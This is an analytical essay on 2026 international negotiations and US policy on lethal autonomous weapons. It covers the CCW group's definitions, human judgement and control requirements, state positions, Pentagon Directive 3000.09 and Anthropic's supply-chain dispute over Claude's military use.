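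Delegates argued longest over whether the weapon has to be lethal. South Korea suggested adding lethal force to the main sentence. Panama replied that the law of war protects civilians from injury as well as death, and also protects their property from damage. Under the resulting compromise, the weapon must be able to kill but need not kill every time it is used. Phalanx would seem to qualify because it can shoot at crewed helicopters and boats, but an interceptor that can hit only unmanned rockets might not.

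### A loophole for scattered tanks?

On the first day of the final session, states objected to the exception for targets that people have chosen (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026, transcript for 31 August). Ireland called it a loophole because an operator's assessment of a target becomes less reliable the longer the weapon travels and searches, as with the ten tanks that have scattered by the time the drones arrive. Ireland and several other states supported Brazil's proposal to tie the exception to the moment and circumstances of the attack.

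Bangladesh, Colombia and Panama, following the Red Cross, preferred "group of specific targets" to the draft's "specific group of targets". Bangladesh argued that the draft's wording could let a weapon find individual targets within a broader category, while the alternative makes clear that a person has determined each target.

The chair kept the first version and explained that the group must be one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. The exception does not apply if they name only a class of targets and the weapon selects which members to attack, as with a drone sent to attack "any tank". This is very close to the Pentagon's idea of a specific target group, and it answers Bangladesh's objection fairly well.

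It deals less well with Ireland's. The recorded understanding contains no time limit, so an army could still claim after 20 minutes that its drones were attacking the formation somebody had seen. The better reading is that once the drones can no longer tell those ten tanks from others, they are choosing within a class. The UN's explanation of the term supports this reading. Radio Generation's *UN chief calls for ban on autonomous weapons without human control* (2026) summarises it as saying that weapons may fall outside the category if military personnel decide both the specific target and the timing of the attack.

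### Target-finding software that feeds a weapon

The definition may reach some decision support software after all. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by the lawyer Aurel Sari, examines the change from "functionally integrated" to "operating together". Under the old wording, a component counted only if the weapon needed it. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not count, since the battery can fire without it. Sari argues that the new wording might cover a much looser network, in which one sensor spots an object, a program elsewhere analyses it and a third unit fires. These units may change from one attack to the next, so nobody can list the parts of the weapon in advance.

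The chair maintained that the two wordings mean the same thing. If Sari is right, the definition would cover a program that ranks targets when it sends its rankings to a weapon that fires by itself, but not when it sends them to a human reviewer. Read literally, the definition might cover the program even if it is merely able to send rankings to such a weapon. States might then have to review the program's legality as they review a new weapon under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war. Sari doubts that this was clearly intended.

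Even the broad reading excludes software that only suggests targets for a human to approve, which critics consider a serious omission. In Gulf News' *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?*, an AFP report from November, the security researcher Jean-Marc Rickli calls the Geneva agenda "very narrow" because it leaves out target generation, a growing use of AI. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, of the French Institute of International Relations, asks what kind of supervision would ensure that an operator exercises judgement instead of rubber-stamping.

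This gap has an odd result in the December draft, which tells states to prevent and reduce automation bias as far as possible, but only for lethal autonomous weapons. Supervisors can trust a machine too much, but the provision would not apply to the person most likely to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it, a reviewer with a long list of nominations.

One reason for the narrower scope is that the group's task was to discuss autonomous weapons, and it barely reached consensus on those. Another is that decision support covers everything from a map to Lavender, so a definition that included it could regulate ordinary staff work as a weapon. A third is that the law of war already applies to an officer who approves a strike, though it also applies to a captain who activates an autonomous weapon, and most governments still think more detailed rules would help in that case. The same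 argument supports rules for approval, perhaps in a separate text.

### "Context-appropriate human judgement and control"

The December draft's central requirement is that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" must ensure that the use and effects of these weapons comply with the law. "Context-appropriate" means that the amount varies with the weapon, the place and the task. The draft lists five measures that states should take, among others:

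- keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations;
- make sure that those responsible can anticipate and control its effects, by limiting target types, duration, area and the number of engagements;
- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning during the mission;
- make sure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself;
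- confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

None of the five measures requires a person to approve a target, and because the fourth says "and/or", none requires a supervisor either. For example, a drone without a radio might hunt launchers over 2 square kilometres for 20 minutes. It may attack three times, cannot change its own instructions, and disables its warhead when its time runs out. If a responsible officer sent it and had good reason to expect what it would do, it could satisfy all five measures even though nobody could stop it.

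A government could reasonably use the word "context-appropriate" to argue that a weapon needs a supervisor in farmland where families live, whatever its limits, but not in empty sea. But the draft names no one to settle such disputes, so each army would judge its own context.

The adopted report keeps a requirement of this kind, which the report's supporters and critics describe as one of control and human judgement. Italy's delegate noted that people may exercise these "directly or indirectly". If indirect control satisfies the requirement, limits set before launch can too. The United States praised the paragraphs explaining the two concepts as critical advances, but Panama regretted that the report lacks some guidance on applying them in practice. France said that limits on a weapon changing its own mission parameters still needed work, so the third measure appears to have been weakened.

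### How Türkiye and the Red Cross read it

Hours before the adoption, Türkiye recorded its own interpretation. It does not accept that the references to control and human judgement create any legal standard beyond the existing law of war, or that they require constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. In its view, a weapon may perform autonomous functions, such as navigating or protecting itself, within mission parameters that a human has authorised. Türkiye added that "must" in the text reflects only the obligations each state already has, and that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding treaty.

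Türkiye, whose state-owned company STM makes the Kargu-2, has an interest in a permissive reading. But its second point is hard to dispute, because the December measures clearly allow a weapon to act within limits without constant control. Its first point is more doubtful. In December, the chair moved human judgement and control from the draft's part on existing law to its part on obligations specific to these weapons, which suggests he thought they added something to existing law. But he was only the chair, and the report is not binding, so Türkiye can keep its reading for now.

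The ICRC considered the July draft good enough to start negotiations but too weak for a treaty, and it proposed two additions. The first would prohibit autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence, or whose target profile represents a person. The second would allow other autonomous weapons to target only *military objectives by nature*, such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars.

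One of the ICRC's reasons is that a weapon cannot detect when a person or vehicle stops being a lawful target. A soldier may be wounded or trying to surrender. A civilian bus may carry troops in the morning, which makes it a lawful target, and schoolchildren in the afternoon, whereas a tank is always a military object. The ICRC also expects weapons built to attack people to spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals.

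Under these proposals, a weapon's legality would depend on what it targets rather than on who supervises it. A weapon that selects people would be illegal even if an attentive person could stop it, while one that selects tanks could be legal under human override, or possibly with no supervisor if its limits were tight enough. An officer could still approve a strike on a man whom software had nominated, because the definition doesn't cover human approval. The rule would make override safer, but it would not have changed the reported use of Lavender.

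### "Negotiate" becomes "develop"

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November until early on the 21st, was due to make the next decision. In September, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of negotiating binding rules, including 70 full members of the CCW, or 55% of its membership. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument.

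UN talks on autonomous weapons ended without a binding agreement. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. Some delegations refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the group's instructions, so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which relays the Swiss broadcaster RTS.

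The group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and insisted that a binding instrument was still possible, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports. She acknowledged that the Secretary-General had wanted a treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and the Stop Killer Robots campaign called the mandate "watered-down".

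Both descriptions seem fair. For the first time, the group has instructions to produce an instrument rather than just discuss its possible elements. But any member can still block the result in 2028, and three of the states with the most advanced weapons have already shown they are willing to resist.

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate it in another forum. In October 163 states backed a resolution in a committee of the UN General Assembly calling for negotiations, and the Assembly can act by majority vote. Russia considers other forums counterproductive, and India, South Korea and South Africa warned in September against splitting the work. They argue that rules on these weapons are worth little unless the countries that build them take part. The precedent for leaving is the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, which governments also negotiated elsewhere. The United States, Russia and China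 never joined it, but it still bound most of the world. A similar treaty would not stop Russia from using the V2U, though it might make it harder for others to buy similar weapons.

### What individual governments want

Few governments have committed themselves to either arrangement.

| Government | Stated position | What it implies for approval and override |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Existing law is enough; human control matters, but each state should choose its form | Open |
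| China | Rules should keep developing inside the CCW, by consensus | Its September statement expressed no preference |
| India | More discussion and exchange of national practice; no stigma for new technology | Open |
| Austria | Humans must always remain in control, under a binding protocol | Excludes weapons without human control; does not choose between the two |
| France | A human must stay in the decision-making loop | Sounds like approval, but "partially autonomous" weapons are allowed |
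| Britain | "Context-appropriate human involvement" | Open |

Russia's delegate told the September meeting that he saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. He also called human control important for complying with the law. If every state chooses the form of that control, a Russian commander who sets a weapon's search area before launch can count as exercising it.

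France comes closest to requiring approval. Gulf News reports that France rejects lethal autonomous weapons but permits partially autonomous ones. Rear Admiral Vincent Sebastien, of the French defence ministry's AI agency, described the human role as "appropriate control" by a commander, whose scope depends on the operation and on how critical the system is. This standard is more flexible than requiring a person in the loop. It could mean that an officer approves each target in a city, while a warship's crew only supervises.

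Britain's armed forces are reportedly considering strikes without human approval, though the reports do not describe a decision. The written policy would need little relaxing to allow such strikes, because it requires "context-appropriate human involvement", which never meant approval of each target. Ministers have made the stricter promise of a human in the loop, and Al Carns has already qualified it.

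### The Pentagon's directive

The main American rule is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and the weapons go through reviews to check that their design allows this. The directive does not require a human in the loop. The Congressional Research Service points out that it sorts weapons by the operator's role in choosing and attacking targets, not by how sophisticated the technology is.

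The directive permits all the arrangements but requires more review for some. Supervised weapons that qualify for the defensive exemption skip the special senior review, while weapons with no supervisor generally need it. A commander's decision about where and when to activate an unsupervised weapon might count as an appropriate level of human judgment, even if it comes well before the weapon finds a target.

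Defenders of this approach can reasonably argue that a fixed requirement of human approval would be foolish for a ship under missile attack. The weakness is that the same flexible word covers both the ship and the farmland. The review is supposed to distinguish the two cases, so its quality matters more than the word itself.

The directive is also only departmental policy, which the executive branch can rewrite without a vote in Congress. *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reports that in June 2026 President Trump directed the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster. *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, Formosa Deportiva's Spanish version of a Bloomberg story, reports that the presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. Counting from 5 June, that period ended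 on 3 September, the day before the CCW group adopted its report. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is still the latest public version.

### The new targeting doctrine

The directive governs which weapons the Pentagon may develop and field. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine is more relevant to approval because it describes how staff choose what to attack. The April 2026 revision of the doctrine added a chapter on the future of targeting, which mentions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". This describes override or something close to it.

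NDTV reports that the same text recognises "serious moral and legal dilemmas" in relying on AI alone and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but contains none. A spokesperson for the Joint Staff, the senior military headquarters, described the AI chapter and new material on reducing civilian harm as key updates.

The doctrine's forecast gives planners a reason to prepare for such systems, though it does not require anyone to build them. Outsiders have little chance to check how far the preparation has gone, because the latest public edition dates from 2018.

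A Pentagon official promised Bloomberg that a human would be in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and stated that the department's AI technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets. If so, American practice is stricter than the directive, which does not require a human in the loop. The department could therefore change its practice without amending the directive. The promise also leaves officials to decide which decisions count as critical, and it does not cover the rest.

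### Anthropic's line

A supplier can try to set a rule that its government has not. Staff have used Anthropic's model Claude with the Maven targeting system. Anthropic sought assurances that the armed forces would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that relying on a supplier endangers security.

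The courts have split over the designation. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November.

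These rulings concern the government's powers over its suppliers and a company's right to speak. They do not decide whether autonomous weapons are lawful or how much human control a weapon needs.

Apart from the security claim, the government's side has a real argument that elected governments, unlike companies, answer to voters for how they fight. If each supplier wrote its own rules of war, a commander could discover mid-campaign that different parts of one system came with different prohibitions. Anthropic's side can answer that a company isn't commanding anyone when it declines to sell a product for one purpose, and that the armed forces can buy from someone else.

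Another criticism is that the line is in the wrong place. Rosa Villar's objection to software that gives a reviewer a finished target profile applies even if a person approves every strike. Claude's reported role in the war with Iran was permitted, since humans were supposed to make every final decision. Nobody has shown that a language model summarised the file on the Minab school and left out a doubtful date, but if one did, a ban on autonomous weapons would not have covered the mistake.

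The line is easier to defend on the grounds that a supplier can enforce it. A contract can forbid connecting a model to a weapon that selects targets and fires by itself, and an engineer can often tell whether someone has done so. A company would find it much harder to learn whether a reviewer spent 20 seconds or ten minutes on a target, or whether a colonel had set a quota. The line also excludes weapons that can fire without anyone's approval, and even a hurried reviewer may refuse some wrong targets.

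The scope of a company's promise not to let its model run "fully autonomous" weapons depends on what "autonomous" means. Under the Pentagon's and the CCW's definitions, a weapon with a human supervisor is autonomous, so the promise would rule out weapons that a person supervises and can only override. If "fully autonomous" means only a weapon that nobody supervises, as many people use the term, the company could keep its promise while its model ran a weapon that gave someone six seconds to object.
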